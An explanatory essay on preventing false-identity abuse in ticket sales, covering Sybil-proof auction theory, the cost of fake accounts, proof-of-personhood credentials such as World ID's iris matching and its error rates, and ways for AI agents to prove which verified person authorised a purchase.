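2. The same is true of any bid above 80 dollars. In such a crowd, almost every dollar of value above 80 therefore adds a dollar to Ann's gain, so her total gain is at least about 20 dollars. She can't do worse against one rival than against many, so she must gain at least 20 dollars against a single rival who bids 80. In general, the higher of two bidders gains at least the difference between the bids.

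3. Now suppose Ann's only rival is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100 dollars. The average difference between their bids is 50 dollars, so her average gain must be at least 50. But it must also be exactly 50, because the rule treats the two alike and always gives the good to one of them. Ann's gain therefore equals the difference and falls to zero when the rival also bids 100. Since her gain is the area under the curve of *x*, a lower bid can have no chance against a bid of 100. The higher of two bidders always wins.

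4. Suppose this holds for some number of bidders, but that with one more, a bid below the highest sometimes wins. In the smaller auction, a bidder tied for the highest bid gains nothing by being honest. By adding a false bidder she could turn it into the larger auction and make a gain, which Sybil-proofness forbids. The highest bidder must therefore win in auctions of every size, and incentive compatibility sets the price at the second-highest bid.

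This result is strong because Pan and colleagues test only a very simple attack, in which a bidder bids honestly under her own name and adds one false bidder. A more elaborate sale format does not help either. They show that if bidders in a symmetric format have a strategy that is best whatever the others do, even one using false names, a seller could get the same outcome by just asking for bids, and nobody would gain by cheating.

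The seller can use other rules by giving up one of the axioms, though not all of these rules would be useful. One of Pan and colleagues' examples gives up non-wastefulness by halving the chance of a sale with every extra bidder. With ten bidders, the seller would sell the good about once in a thousand attempts. A raffle in which each person's chance is proportional to what they spend gives up incentive compatibility. Ten raffle tickets have the same chance of winning whether they are held under one name or ten, so the organiser need not check identities. But richer buyers can afford more chances, and the losers pay as well.

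### A draw that passes a weaker test

The theorem requires that false names never help, whatever the other bidders do. Pan and colleagues also try a weaker, Bayesian test, which a kind of lottery passes. A sales rule passes this test if a bidder can't expect to gain from false names, given her beliefs about the other bidders and assuming that they each bid honestly under one name.

The seller sets a threshold that rises with the number of bids. If at least two bids reach it, the seller draws the winner from those bidders, and the winner pays the threshold. Otherwise the seller runs a second-price auction. A buyer who adds false bids raises the threshold, so she pays more if she wins the draw.

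This draw would do little for poorer fans. Suppose 4,000 people bid for one ticket, and its value to them is spread evenly between 0 and 250 dollars. The threshold would be 249.94 dollars. On average one person would reach it, and a draw would happen only about a quarter of the time. A fan who could pay at most 150 dollars would never be in the draw. The assumption that no one else uses false names also fits a ticket sale poorly.

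### Several tickets

Pan and colleagues found a rule, other than an auction, that withstands false identities when a seller has several identical goods and each bidder wants only one (unit-demand bidders). With two tickets, if the third-highest bid is less than half the highest, the top two bidders win and each pay the third bid. Otherwise, the seller draws two winners from the top three bidders and sets the payments so that honest bidding is best.

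Suppose one ticket is worth 100 dollars to Ann and two other people bid 60 each. The third bid is more than half of hers, so the seller holds a draw. She has a two in three chance of a ticket and pays 20 dollars on average, so her expected gain is about 47 dollars. If she adds a false bidder at 100 dollars, her two names take two of the three places in the draw, so she is certain of at least one ticket. But the two names together pay 80 dollars on average, so her expected gain falls to 20 dollars.

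A reseller can sell the second ticket too, so it is not a unit-demand bidder. If each ticket is worth 100 dollars to the reseller, then by using two names it can expect to get one and a third tickets, worth about 133 dollars, for the same 80 dollars. The false name therefore raises its gain from 47 to 53 dollars.

For a sale of 1,000 tickets, the same rule would draw 1,000 winners from the top 1,001 bidders, leaving out only one, as long as the 1,001st bid was at least a thousandth of the highest. The counterexample proves that an auction is not the only possible rule here, but this rule would hardly help fans who can't outbid others. If all the bidders were resellers who valued every ticket equally, the tickets would be like one divisible good, and Pan and colleagues' theorem would apply again. A real sale has both fans and resellers, and these results do not settle which rules would work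 there.

Even auctions can be vulnerable to false names when people want tickets together. Yokoo and colleagues studied the standard auction for several goods, which charges each winner for the loss their presence causes other bidders. It withstands false names if all the tickets are identical and no bidder values an additional ticket more than the previous one. A fan who wants one ticket and a reseller who values every ticket equally both meet the second condition.

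Suppose a couple would pay 12 dollars for two seats together and nothing for one, while a reseller values each seat at 7 dollars. If the reseller bids under one name, it wins both seats and pays 12 dollars, the value the couple loses. If it bids 7 dollars for one seat under one name and 7 dollars for the other seat under a second name, it still wins both but pays only 10 dollars. Without the first name's bid, the couple would win the pair and get 12 dollars of value. With that bid, the couple gets nothing and the second name gets a seat worth 7 dollars. The auction charges the first name the difference, 5 dollars, and charges the second name the same amount for the same reason. Yokoo and colleagues prove that when bidders may want such combinations, no false-name-proof auction can always give the goods to the people who value them most.

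More recent work covers bidders with fixed budgets. In *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an auction of a divisible good in which the price rises steadily. A bidder secures part of the good whenever the others can no longer take up everything that remains. They prove that nobody gains by splitting a budget among false names, provided the names do not together claim more money than the person has. The seller can enforce this by holding the money in advance, because the same dollar can't be deposited under two names. Some sellers ask for deposits for the same reason.

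### Why charging for each identity often fails

Pan and colleagues leave open which rules would work if false identities had a small cost. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) gives a general condition for large markets: the cost of maintaining identities must grow at least as fast as the gain from having them. In the ticket draw, a charge of about $37.50 per identity would be enough.

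A charge high enough to deter the first false entry would cost fans as much as the low ticket price saves them, because honest fans would have to pay it too. If 4,000 fans paid 37.50 dollars each, they would spend 150,000 dollars in total, which equals the total saving on 1,000 tickets sold at 150 dollars below the resale price.

A lower charge might still work if resellers had to pay more than fans, but they often pay less. Sellers usually ask for something that costs money to get, such as a phone number, a device or an internet address, and one of these can often support several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, call the resulting saving identity amortization. Suppose a phone number costs *K*, can verify *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c* to set up. If every account needs its own number, *g* accounts cost

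*g*(*K* + *c*).

If accounts can share numbers, they cost

*K*⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A fan with one account pays *K* + *c* either way. A reseller with many accounts pays only about *K*/*m* + *c* for each.

Maleki and colleagues applied this to Google accounts, using prices that another team published in 2014. A code that verified one account cost 14 cents, and a SIM card bought in bulk cost between 14 and 42 cents. They assumed that a card could verify five accounts, because 58 per cent of abusive accounts used phone numbers that supported five or more. An email address and paying someone to solve a puzzle added about half a cent per account. On these figures, a defender who assumed that every account needed its own code or card would overestimate the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

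Market prices at the time fit this explanation. The cheapest verified Google accounts sold for 8.5 cents, while verifying one with its own phone number cost at least 14.6 cents. So sellers were probably using the same number for several accounts or getting numbers from a cheaper source, such as free internet phone numbers.

Raising the price of verification can hurt only honest users. When SIM cards cost 42 cents, someone who needs one account buys a code for 14 cents, while an attacker who wants 60 accounts buys 12 cards. Maleki and colleagues compared several changes, assuming that the attacker always switches to the cheapest option:

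| Change | Added cost for 60 false accounts | Added cost for one honest account |
|---|---|---|
| Codes cost 1 cent more | 0 | 1 cent |
| SIM cards cost 1 cent more | 12 cents | 0 |
| Every account costs 1 cent more to set up | 60 cents | 1 cent |
| At most three accounts per number | 3.36 dollars | 0 |

A limit of three accounts per phone number eliminates the attacker's saving. If SIM cards cost only 14 cents, the limit has to be one, which would prevent family members who share a phone from each having an account.

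For tickets, the low price of phone numbers matters more than sharing. At these 2014 prices, 6,000 verified accounts would cost the reseller about 200 to 540 dollars with shared SIM cards, or about 870 dollars with a separate code for each account. The expected gain before these costs is 90,000 dollars. In 2024–25, a code cost about 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain, so even at the US price, 6,000 codes would cost less than 1,600 dollars. Limiting each phone number to one account would end the sharing but leave the reseller with nearly all of its profit.

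Limits per internet address have a similar weakness. Tor, a network that hides users' identities by passing traffic through volunteers' servers, limits how many servers may share an address. In 2023 it raised this limit from two to eight. An attacker needed 938 servers to control a quarter of those that act as directories for hidden sites, so the change cut the number of addresses required from 469 to 118. Using a cost model, Maleki and colleagues estimate that this made the attack between 8 and 72 per cent cheaper, depending on how much an address costs compared with running a server. They found no evidence that anyone carried out such an attack.

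The formula covers accounts that exist at the same time, but a reseller can also reuse accounts in later sales. If a reseller enters 50 draws a year and a fan enters two, a phone number costs the reseller one twenty-fifth as much per draw.

### What proof of personhood adds

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system. A charge for each identity applies to a fan's only account as well as the reseller's 6,000th. A personhood check can instead keep each person's first account cheap and refuse a second.

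If the check works, the seller no longer needs a rule that can withstand false names. Pan and colleagues show that without this requirement, a seller who sets the right payments can use any symmetric rule that always allocates the good and never gives a higher bidder a worse chance. Such rules include a draw with equal chances and, for a divisible good, equal shares. Weitzman's comparison favours these rules when people's needs are similar but their incomes differ widely. Without a way to count people, a seller using them would give each account, rather than each person, an equal chance.

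In the ticket draw, a reseller who can buy identities for 10 cents each can expect a profit of about $134,900. Limiting each person to one claim reduces that to about $37.50. As Douceur's argument implies, sellers still have to trust whoever carries out the check, because if an issuer accepts one person twice, every seller will accept the false identity.

Real people can also stand in for false identities. Pan and colleagues count asking a friend to take part on your behalf as a Sybil attack, but a personhood check would accept the friend. A reseller could pay strangers to do the same. In this draw, it could afford to offer up to about $37.50 for the first claim from someone who would not otherwise have entered.

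## How a person proves to be one distinct human

A venue can't examine thousands of buyers in the few minutes after a sale opens, so someone has to check them beforehand. An issuer, such as a government, charity or company, checks each person once and gives them a personhood credential to use with any seller that accepts it. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), which Soliman and South helped write, sets two requirements for such a system.

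The first requirement is credential limits. The issuer gives each person at most one credential. It also makes credentials expire, or checks from time to time that each credential is still with its original holder. The second requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. The holder uses a different pseudonym with each seller, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the issuer and all the sellers pool their records.

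It is hard to recognise returning buyers without also being able to track what they buy, though either requirement is easy to meet alone. A passport office could enforce a purchase limit by logging every purchase under the buyer's name, and a machine that gave an anonymous token to anyone who pressed a button would fully protect privacy.

### From enrolment to a second claim

Suppose a fan called Maya wants to enter the venue's draw for 1,000 tickets.

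1. She enrols by giving the issuer evidence that she is a real person. The evidence usually depends on something offline that software can't do for her, such as standing in front of a scanner or holding a passport.

2. The issuer checks whether she has enrolled before. If it relies on passports, it can look up her passport number in a list of those already used. If it relies on irises, it has to compare hers with everyone else's.

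3. Maya's phone creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key that the issuer adds to its list of valid credentials. The issuer accepts one public key from each person, and it need not record which one is hers.

4. When the draw opens, Maya has to show that she holds a valid credential. If she showed her public key, every seller would see the same key and could compare notes. Her phone instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the venue that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that she holds a private key matching some public key on the issuer's list.

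5. That proof alone would let her enter ten times, because the venue couldn't tell that all ten entries came from the same person. Her phone therefore also sends a nullifier, a code that it computes from her credential and the sale.

In a simple version, the nullifier is

*N* = *H*(*k*, *s*),

where *k* is her private key, *s* identifies the sale, and *H* is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The zero-knowledge proof also covers this calculation, so she can't make up a code. If she enters again, her phone produces the same *N* and the venue rejects the entry. In another sale *s* is different, so she gets a new code that looks unrelated to the old one. Adler and colleagues trace the method to designs for digital cash, which used unique codes to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

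A seller has to decide what counts as the same sale. In World ID, an iris-based system, the nullifier depends on the user, the seller and a named action, according to *Crate world_id_primitives*, part of its code documentation. Nethermind's developer guide *Nullifier Tracking* explains that the same person gets a different nullifier for each action. If the venue treats its presale and its general sale as two actions, Maya can enter both as a new person. She can also enter twice if two ticket companies each sell half the seats, because the system deliberately prevents them from matching their customers. An artist who wants one ticket per fan would need both companies to use a common check. World ID also has a session nullifier for repeated contact with a user, but it does not guarantee uniqueness, so a venue that used it to count people would not enforce any limit.

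If Maya loses her phone and the issuer kept no record of which public key was hers, it can't cancel her old credential when she asks for a replacement. The new key would give her a new nullifier and a second entry in the draw. Adler and colleagues suggest giving credentials short lives, so that someone who loses one can wait for it to expire before getting another. An issuer that does record which key is hers can replace her credential at once, but she gives up some privacy.

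### What makes a second identity hard to get

Issuers differ most in how they check for an earlier enrolment. Each method depends on something that a person can't easily obtain twice.

Identity documents rely on the state's records, so a private issuer can use them without building a new register. The issuer can record that someone has used a passport without recording which credential it issued in return. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that the issuer can verify electronically. A photograph of a driving licence is much weaker evidence because AI tools can fake both the photograph and a matching selfie. Documents also don't match people one to one, because someone with two nationalities can hold two passports and, according to Adler and colleagues, about 850 million people have no official identity document.

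Biometric systems tie each registration to a person's body, so one person can't easily register twice. Nearly everyone has an iris or a fingerprint, so these systems can include people whom document checks exclude. But the issuer has to trust its scanners, because a tampered one could submit iris scans that belong to no real person. Adler and colleagues warn that outsiders can't easily verify that purpose-built scanning hardware has no back door.

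In-person gatherings rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Everyone who wants a credential meets at the same hour, in one town or many, and each person receives one credential. This is close to Douceur's requirement that a defender test all identities simultaneously, with attendance replacing the computer puzzle. The method needs no database of biometrics or identity documents. But if nearby towns meet at different times, a reseller can drive between them and collect two credentials. People who can't attend, such as a nurse on shift, get none. The organisers must also be honest about how many credentials they hand out.

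In a social graph, sometimes called a web of trust, a newcomer needs existing members to vouch for her. The issuer checks the first few members in some other way, perhaps at a gathering. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that she has only one account, because her colleagues and her relatives may each vouch for her under a different name without ever meeting. Accepted false accounts can also vouch for more false accounts, as in Douceur's result about vouching. Adler and colleagues suggest that the most fraud-resistant version may also need biometrics, which people may have chosen a social system to avoid.

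### Several issuers and one ticket each

If only one issuer existed, anyone who objected to its methods would have to accept them or stay out of every sale that required a credential. Losing a credential would be more serious, and the issuer would gain a great deal of power. Adler and colleagues therefore want several issuers, each giving one credential per person. People could then choose between an iris scan and a passport check, and competition might improve both. However, the limit would become one credential per person per issuer, so a person who enrols with three issuers could open three accounts.

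Suppose all 4,000 fans in the venue's draw enrol with all three. The draw then has 12,000 entries for 1,000 tickets. Each fan still wins a quarter of a ticket on average, but some win more than once, so only about 919 different people get one.

Uneven enrolment does more harm because it favours people with the time and papers to enrol everywhere. If 1,000 fans hold three credentials each and the other 3,000 hold one, there are 6,000 entries. A fan with one credential has a 17 per cent chance of a ticket instead of 25 per cent, while a fan with three has a 42 per cent chance of at least one.

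A lone reseller with three entries in a draw against 4,000 single-entry fans can expect to make about 112 dollars, a tiny fraction of what a reseller could make with unlimited cheap identities. Adler and colleagues accept a small number of credentials per person because three accounts are much less of a threat than a hundred.

A seller who needs a strict limit of one per person can accept a single issuer, which brings back the problem of power, or choose issuers whose members rarely overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used that card with another issuer. This check can't link an iris to a passport unless an issuer collects both.

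### How World ID compares irises

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. Its strongest check requires a visit to an Orb, a purpose-built camera that photographs both eyes and checks that a live person is present. Software then turns each iris into a code. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of an older World white paper, explains that filters measure the pattern of light and dark at many points, and the software stores each result as a pair of bits.

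*Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes the check for duplicates. Each iris code has 12,800 bits and a mask marking those hidden by eyelashes or other obstructions. The software calculates what fraction of the bits visible in both codes differ. Codes from different eyes differ in about half of these bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Codes from the same eye differ in fewer, but hardly ever in none, because two biometric samples are never identical, as the World Bank's *About This Primer* points out. The issuer therefore has to choose a threshold below which two codes count as coming from the same eye.

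A tilted head rotates the pattern, so the software tries each new code in 31 positions. Checking both eyes takes 62 comparisons for every enrolled person, or about 1.1 billion for a database of 18 million people.

One company holding 18 million iris codes would be an obvious target for thieves, and might misuse the codes itself. In the design that Bloemen and colleagues published for World ID, the Orb splits each code among three separate parties. The parties then compare codes using secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate with data that no single party can read.

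For this purpose, the software writes each visible bit as 1 or −1 and each hidden bit as 0. It multiplies two codes position by position and adds up the results, so every agreement adds 1 and every disagreement subtracts 1. If *m* bits are visible in both codes and *t* is the threshold, the codes match when the total is greater than

(1 − 2*t*)*m*.

Suppose 10,000 bits are visible in both codes and 2,500 of them disagree. The total is the 7,500 bits that agree minus the 2,500 that disagree, which is 5,000. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the total has to exceed 4,000, so the codes match.

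In the basic version, the Orb splits each of these values into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, ignoring multiples of 65,536. A value of 1 might become 20,000, 50,000 and 61,073, which add up to 131,073, or twice 65,536 plus 1. Each party gets two of the three numbers and can't work out the value without the third. The parties can multiply and add these numbers by exchanging some scrambled data, and they learn only whether anyone in the database matched.

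This protection fails if two of the parties pool their numbers. Bloemen and colleagues also assume that every party follows the procedure, even if it tries to learn about the data, but they say the design can be adapted to handle parties that cheat. Their test system, with eight high-end graphics processors per party, made 4.29 billion comparisons a second. At that speed, checking one applicant against 18 million people would take about a quarter of a second.

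According to a company statement quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb encrypts the data it generates for the credential, sends them to the user's phone and then deletes its own copy. The user then controls the copy on the phone, but the parties must keep their parts of the code to recognise someone who returns. Several data protection regulators have ruled on how World handles this information.

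World released World ID 4.0 in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that users can now recover an account, replace its keys and use it on several devices. Since the nullifier depends on the user, replacing a key should not give anyone a second entry.

### Why the check gets harder as the database grows

An issuer can make two kinds of mistake. In a false match, the issuer turns away an honest newcomer because she looks like someone already in the database. In a missed duplicate, the issuer fails to recognise someone who has enrolled before and gives that person a second credential.

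False matches become more common as more people enrol, because each newcomer has more chances to resemble somebody. If each comparison has a probability *p* of a false match and *n* people have enrolled, the chance that an honest newcomer gets flagged is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which is roughly *np* when *np* is small. World had enrolled about 18 million people in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* put the number at 17.9 million. Both figures come from the company. With 18 million people enrolled and a false match rate of one in a billion, the issuer would wrongly flag 1.8 per cent of newcomers, or about 18,000 of the next million.

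The best measurements of this rate come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST searched for 315,000 iris images among 3.9 million from a population in a different part of the world, making 1.2 trillion comparisons (Daugman, 2023, *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*). It used two separate populations so that a person enrolled twice under different names would not be counted as a false match. Some early databases had this problem because paid student volunteers had changed their names to enrol again.

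The table applies several rates to databases of 18 million and 1 billion people. It treats each enrolled person as one comparison, so the rates have to include the effect of trying many rotations.

| Chance of a false match per comparison | Basis | Newcomers wrongly flagged, 18 million enrolled | Newcomers wrongly flagged, 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 165 million | NIST, one eye, 31% of bits may disagree | 10% | nearly all |
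| 1 in 1 billion | Illustration | 1.8% | 63% |
| 1 in 2 billion | NIST, one eye, 30% may disagree | 0.9% | 39% |
| 1 in 40 billion | NIST, one eye, 28% may disagree | 0.045% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | Illustration | 0.002% | 0.1% |

A small change in the threshold makes a large difference to the false-match rate. Even NIST's test, with 1.2 trillion comparisons, was too small to measure the last rate reliably, because it would produce only about one false match at that rate. Daugman invented the iris code, so he has an interest in its success, but his predictions were mostly within a factor of two of NIST's results. In an earlier study of border-crossing records, *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), he found a false-match rate below one in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds.

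These tests used other iris codes and cameras, so their error rates may not apply to World's system. In World's own test, published in the *IRIS Performance Card*, the software missed fewer than one in 10,000 true matches when set to a false match rate of one in a million. The test covered only 98 people, mostly paid participants. At that false match rate, comparing one of a newcomer's eyes against 18 million enrolled people would produce about 18 false matches.

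Checking both eyes can solve this problem. If both have to match and their errors are independent, the false match rate falls from one in a million for one eye to one in a trillion. Daugman calculates in the same way that a strict two-eye test would have a rate of about one in 10²⁰, though nobody has measured a rate that low. At that rate, even a single false match among 12 billion people would be unlikely.

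Requiring both eyes to match also makes it easier to enrol twice, because a bad image of one eye is enough to hide a duplicate. The old World white paper gives figures from NIST's tests for a leading program made by the Japanese company NEC. With one eye, it had a false match rate of one in 100 million and missed 4.5 per cent of true matches. If the errors of the two eyes are independent, the rules compare as follows for 18 million people:

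| Rule | Honest newcomers turned away | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|
| A match in either eye counts | 30% | 0.2% |
| Both eyes must match | almost none | 8.8% |

When the image of one eye is bad, the image of the other often is too, so the true difference in missed duplicates is probably smaller. The issuer can also reduce false matches by tightening the threshold. Daugman reports that in NIST's tests, this could cut false matches by a factor of at least 10,000 while less than doubling missed matches.

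According to the white paper, the either-eye rule would break down after a few million users, and enrolling billions would require both eyes to match. Bloemen and colleagues, however, say that comparing both eyes protects against missed duplicates, which is the purpose of the either-eye rule. The choice greatly affects honest applicants. At a one-eye rate of one in a billion, the either-eye rule would turn away about 3.5 per cent of newcomers today.

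Missed duplicates do not become more common as the database grows, because a returning person only has to avoid matching their own earlier record. In 2013 NIST found that some programs missed fewer than 1.5 per cent of enrolled people when searching a database of 1.6 million, and about half as many when they used both eyes. In 2018 it found that two of the leading programs missed about 0.8 per cent at a setting that wrongly matched one in 1,000 strangers. A person trying to enrol twice can also interfere with the image. Forrester notes that alcohol widens the pupil and may prevent a match. Someone who drank before a second enrolment could therefore be accepted as a new person.

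False matches may also affect some groups more than others. Daugman finds that iris patterns vary less in some ethnic groups, with a sample of West African irises near the low end of the range. At a 28 per cent threshold, his figures imply that false matches are nearly 60 times as common at the bottom of this range as at the top. A database of 18 million people from a single group would wrongly flag about 0.14 per cent of newcomers if the group were at the bottom and 0.002 per cent if it were at the top.

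A person turned away by mistake may have trouble appealing, because the three-party design can hide which record matched hers. This prevents anyone from learning whose irises resemble each other, but a reviewer would also be unable to compare the two records.

Face recognition fails at this task much sooner. Daugman takes one false match in 1,000 comparisons as a good result for faces. A group of *N* people contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and a false match somewhere among them becomes likelier than not when *N* reaches about

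√(1.386/*p*).

If a face recognition program falsely matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, a group of only 38 is more likely than not to contain a false match. Even at one in a million, a newcomer compared with 18 million faces would falsely match about 18 of them. About one person in a hundred has an identical twin. The face recognition programs that NIST tested could not tell identical twins apart, but their iris codes differ.

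### What an Orb, a document and a selfie each prove

World ID offers three levels of verification, and Axios reports that each company using it chooses which to require. In April, World ranked a selfie lowest, an official identity document in the middle and an Orb scan highest. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that by October World was using names that describe the evidence better. Proof of Human requires an Orb and shows that the holder is a unique person. Proof of Presence needs only a quick check on a phone. Proof of Attributes uses government credentials to confirm details such as age or nationality.

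A selfie is useful when the software only has to compare one face with one stored picture. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a stranger who picks up Maya's phone would nearly always fail the check. World uses selfies this way when a user authorises an AI agent. To check that Maya has no other account, the software would have to compare her face with everyone else's, and it would find thousands of false matches. A selfie can help to show that someone is present, or that the person holding the phone is its owner, but it can't enforce a limit of one ticket per person.

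Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand* reports that document credentials worked in 13 countries by December 2025, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Someone can use a passport to prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name, but she could do this for two accounts. For a one-per-person sale, the issuer must also ensure that each document supports only one account.

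World used to base its advice to developers on how much money was at stake. An older version of World ID's *Proof of Personhood* warned against relying on its phone check for a promotion worth 250 dollars, because people would profit from creating false accounts, but called it adequate for an action worth a few cents. Another version of the World ID guide recommended the Orb wherever users had a financial incentive. A 100-dollar ticket that resells for 250 dollars creates such an incentive, as do the tickets that artists can now reserve for verified humans through World's Concert Kit. But a venue that requires the Orb has far fewer possible customers. World ID had only about 1.1 million users in North America in March 2026, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Axios.

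## How an AI agent shows which person it acts for

Maya will be at work when the venue's draw opens. Her personhood credential gives her one entry, which she tells her AI agent to use for one Saturday ticket at no more than 120 dollars, including fees. The easiest way for the agent to enter is to log in to the venue's website with her password, but then the venue can't tell the agent from Maya.

South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online logins. If the agent buys a ticket for the wrong night, the venue's records won't show whether Maya or the agent chose it. South recommends delegation instead, in which the agent identifies itself separately and proves that a particular person gave it limited authority. Several schemes now offer such proof, each for a different stage of the purchase.

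### Maya's instruction

Websites already have a way to give software limited access. With a standard called OAuth 2.0, a traveller can let a calendar app read her flight times from an airline's site without giving the app her password. The app gets a token, a piece of data that lets it read the itinerary and do nothing else. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending this method to AI agents. For Maya, it would work as follows:

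1. She logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed ID token with information about her.
2. She registers her agent with the provider. A separate agent-ID token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a seller can check whether she has withdrawn it.
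4. The agent presents the delegation token to the venue. The venue checks the signatures and confirms that the request is within the limits.

A closely related method, the on-behalf-of flow, puts both identities into a single access token. The *sub* (subject) field identifies Maya, and the *act* (actor) field identifies her agent. The venue can then record who authorised the purchase and which agent made it.

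These tokens prove to the venue that whoever controls Maya's account gave this agent this authority, but not that she has only one account. South and colleagues accept an ordinary email account as the user's identity, so a reseller with 1,000 email accounts could sign 1,000 valid delegation tokens. They suggest combining the tokens with personhood credentials for sites that want to admit only agents acting for real people.

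The tokens also can't prove that the limits match what Maya meant. Ordinary software can enforce a precise rule such as "one ticket, Saturday, at most 120 dollars", even if a malicious web page tricks the agent into trying something else, but "a seat with a good view" is too vague to enforce this way. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then reviews. People may overlook mistakes in the translation, and if the agent asks for approval too often, they start approving without reading.

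The method also reduces Maya's privacy, because the identity provider handles every login and can see which sellers her agent visits. South and colleagues say the provider could give each seller a different pseudonym, or Maya could use a credential that reveals only the facts a seller needs.

### The agent reaches the venue's website

The venue may want to know which company runs an agent before it checks anyone's authority. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, the company that runs an agent signs the agent's web requests with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a registered public key. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which has more than a hundred partners, also verifies an agent's identity for merchants.

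This kind of check proves that a request comes from a known agent service. It would let the venue admit Muse, for example, while blocking anonymous scripts. But a thousand requests from Muse could come from a thousand fans or from one reseller with a thousand accounts. The signature also doesn't show that any AI is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's verified identity.

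### AgentKit counts people instead of agents

World released a toolkit called AgentKit in March 2026 that links AI agents to verified humans. In bykamo's *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, a developer in Kyoto describes using it at a shop that gave a 100 per cent discount, once per person, to agents that could show a verified human was behind them.

The developer created a pair of keys for the agent, then registered its public address in AgentBook, a registry on World's blockchain. To register it, the developer scanned a code with the World app, which produced a zero-knowledge proof from an Orb-verified World ID. AgentBook stored the agent's address next to a nullifier for the person.

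To buy the hat, the agent signed a message with its private key and sent it to the shop's discount service. The service worked out the agent's address from the signature, found the matching person in AgentBook and returned a discount code. The agent added the code to a checkout link, which reduced the price from 100 dollars to zero, and the hat arrived in Kyoto.

World gave away 500 of these hats, and people in the United States, Germany, Japan and Britain claimed all of them. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* reports that they could not get extra hats by creating more agents. This shows that the count works in an ordinary sale, but resellers probably have much less reason to attack it for a promotional hat than for a ticket with a 150-dollar margin.

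Other services use AgentKit to limit ongoing use. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, the search company gives each verified human 100 free searches a month. A person's agents share that allowance, so someone with fifty agents gets no more free searches than someone with one. Once it runs out, the agents have to pay.

The closest match to the venue's draw is a prototype that won a prize at a 2026 programming contest in New York. ETHGlobal's *Proof-of-Human* (2026) describes it as a raffle for scarce goods that gives each verified human one place, whether the person enters through a website or sends an agent. The prototype ran on a test version of World's blockchain, so it faced no real resellers.

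AgentKit proves to a site that a distinct, verified human registered the agent, and that the agent still has the right key. It doesn't prove that the person approved a particular purchase. The developer in Kyoto used the World app only once, to register the agent. After that, the agent could request the discount with its own signature. If Maya's agent entered the draw for Friday instead of Saturday, it would pass the same check.

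AgentKit also seems to give up some of the privacy that World ID's changing nullifiers offer elsewhere. AgentBook has to use the same identifier for all of Maya's agents, or Exa couldn't combine their searches. bykamo noticed that the end of the discount code matched the end of the nullifier from registration, which suggests that the shop used this identifier too. If so, two sites could tell that they had served the same person, though not who she was. The shared identifier could also help two companies that each sell half the seats for a concert enforce a limit of one ticket per fan between them.

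A seller can still break its own limit by checking it carelessly. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity company ChainIT, notes that two simultaneous requests can defeat a limit if both read the same balance. Suppose two of Maya's agents try to buy at the same moment. If the venue's software looks up both requests before recording either, it finds that she has no ticket yet and sells her two. To prevent this, the venue has to check and reserve her claim in a single step before taking payment.

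### The order and the receipt

Suppose Maya's agent wins a place in the draw, and the venue offers it a Saturday seat for $112. Her payment company needs evidence that she agreed to this purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user wanted.

An intent mandate records the instruction, here to buy one Saturday ticket for at most 120 dollars. A cart mandate records approval of a specific purchase, here the 112-dollar seat. Maya can sign the cart mandate herself. If she has approved the task in advance, the agent can create it for her, but only if the purchase meets the conditions of the intent mandate exactly, which a Friday ticket would not. The record of the original instruction matters more when nobody reviews the final basket.

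The two mandates, kept with the receipt, prove to the venue and the payment company what Maya asked for and what her agent bought, which could settle a dispute over a wrong date. But a mandate only shows that a purchase followed the buyer's instructions. A reseller could instruct an agent to buy every ticket below 200 dollars, and the resulting mandates would be valid.

Companies are still working on common rules for this. In April the industry group FIDO Alliance (2026) set up a working group on how agents identify themselves. The alliance is also developing payment specifications that draw on AP2 and on Mastercard's similar system, Verifiable Intent.

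### A test that only AI can pass

In October 2026, Xu and Li of Nankai University proposed Proof-of-Agentness, a test meant to admit AI agents and stop simple scripts, unlike the puzzles many websites use to admit humans and stop software. They want to protect services built for agents from scripts that flood them with junk at almost no cost. The test checks for evidence that a language model is taking part, meaning that the model's output helps to interpret information, choose an action or write a response.

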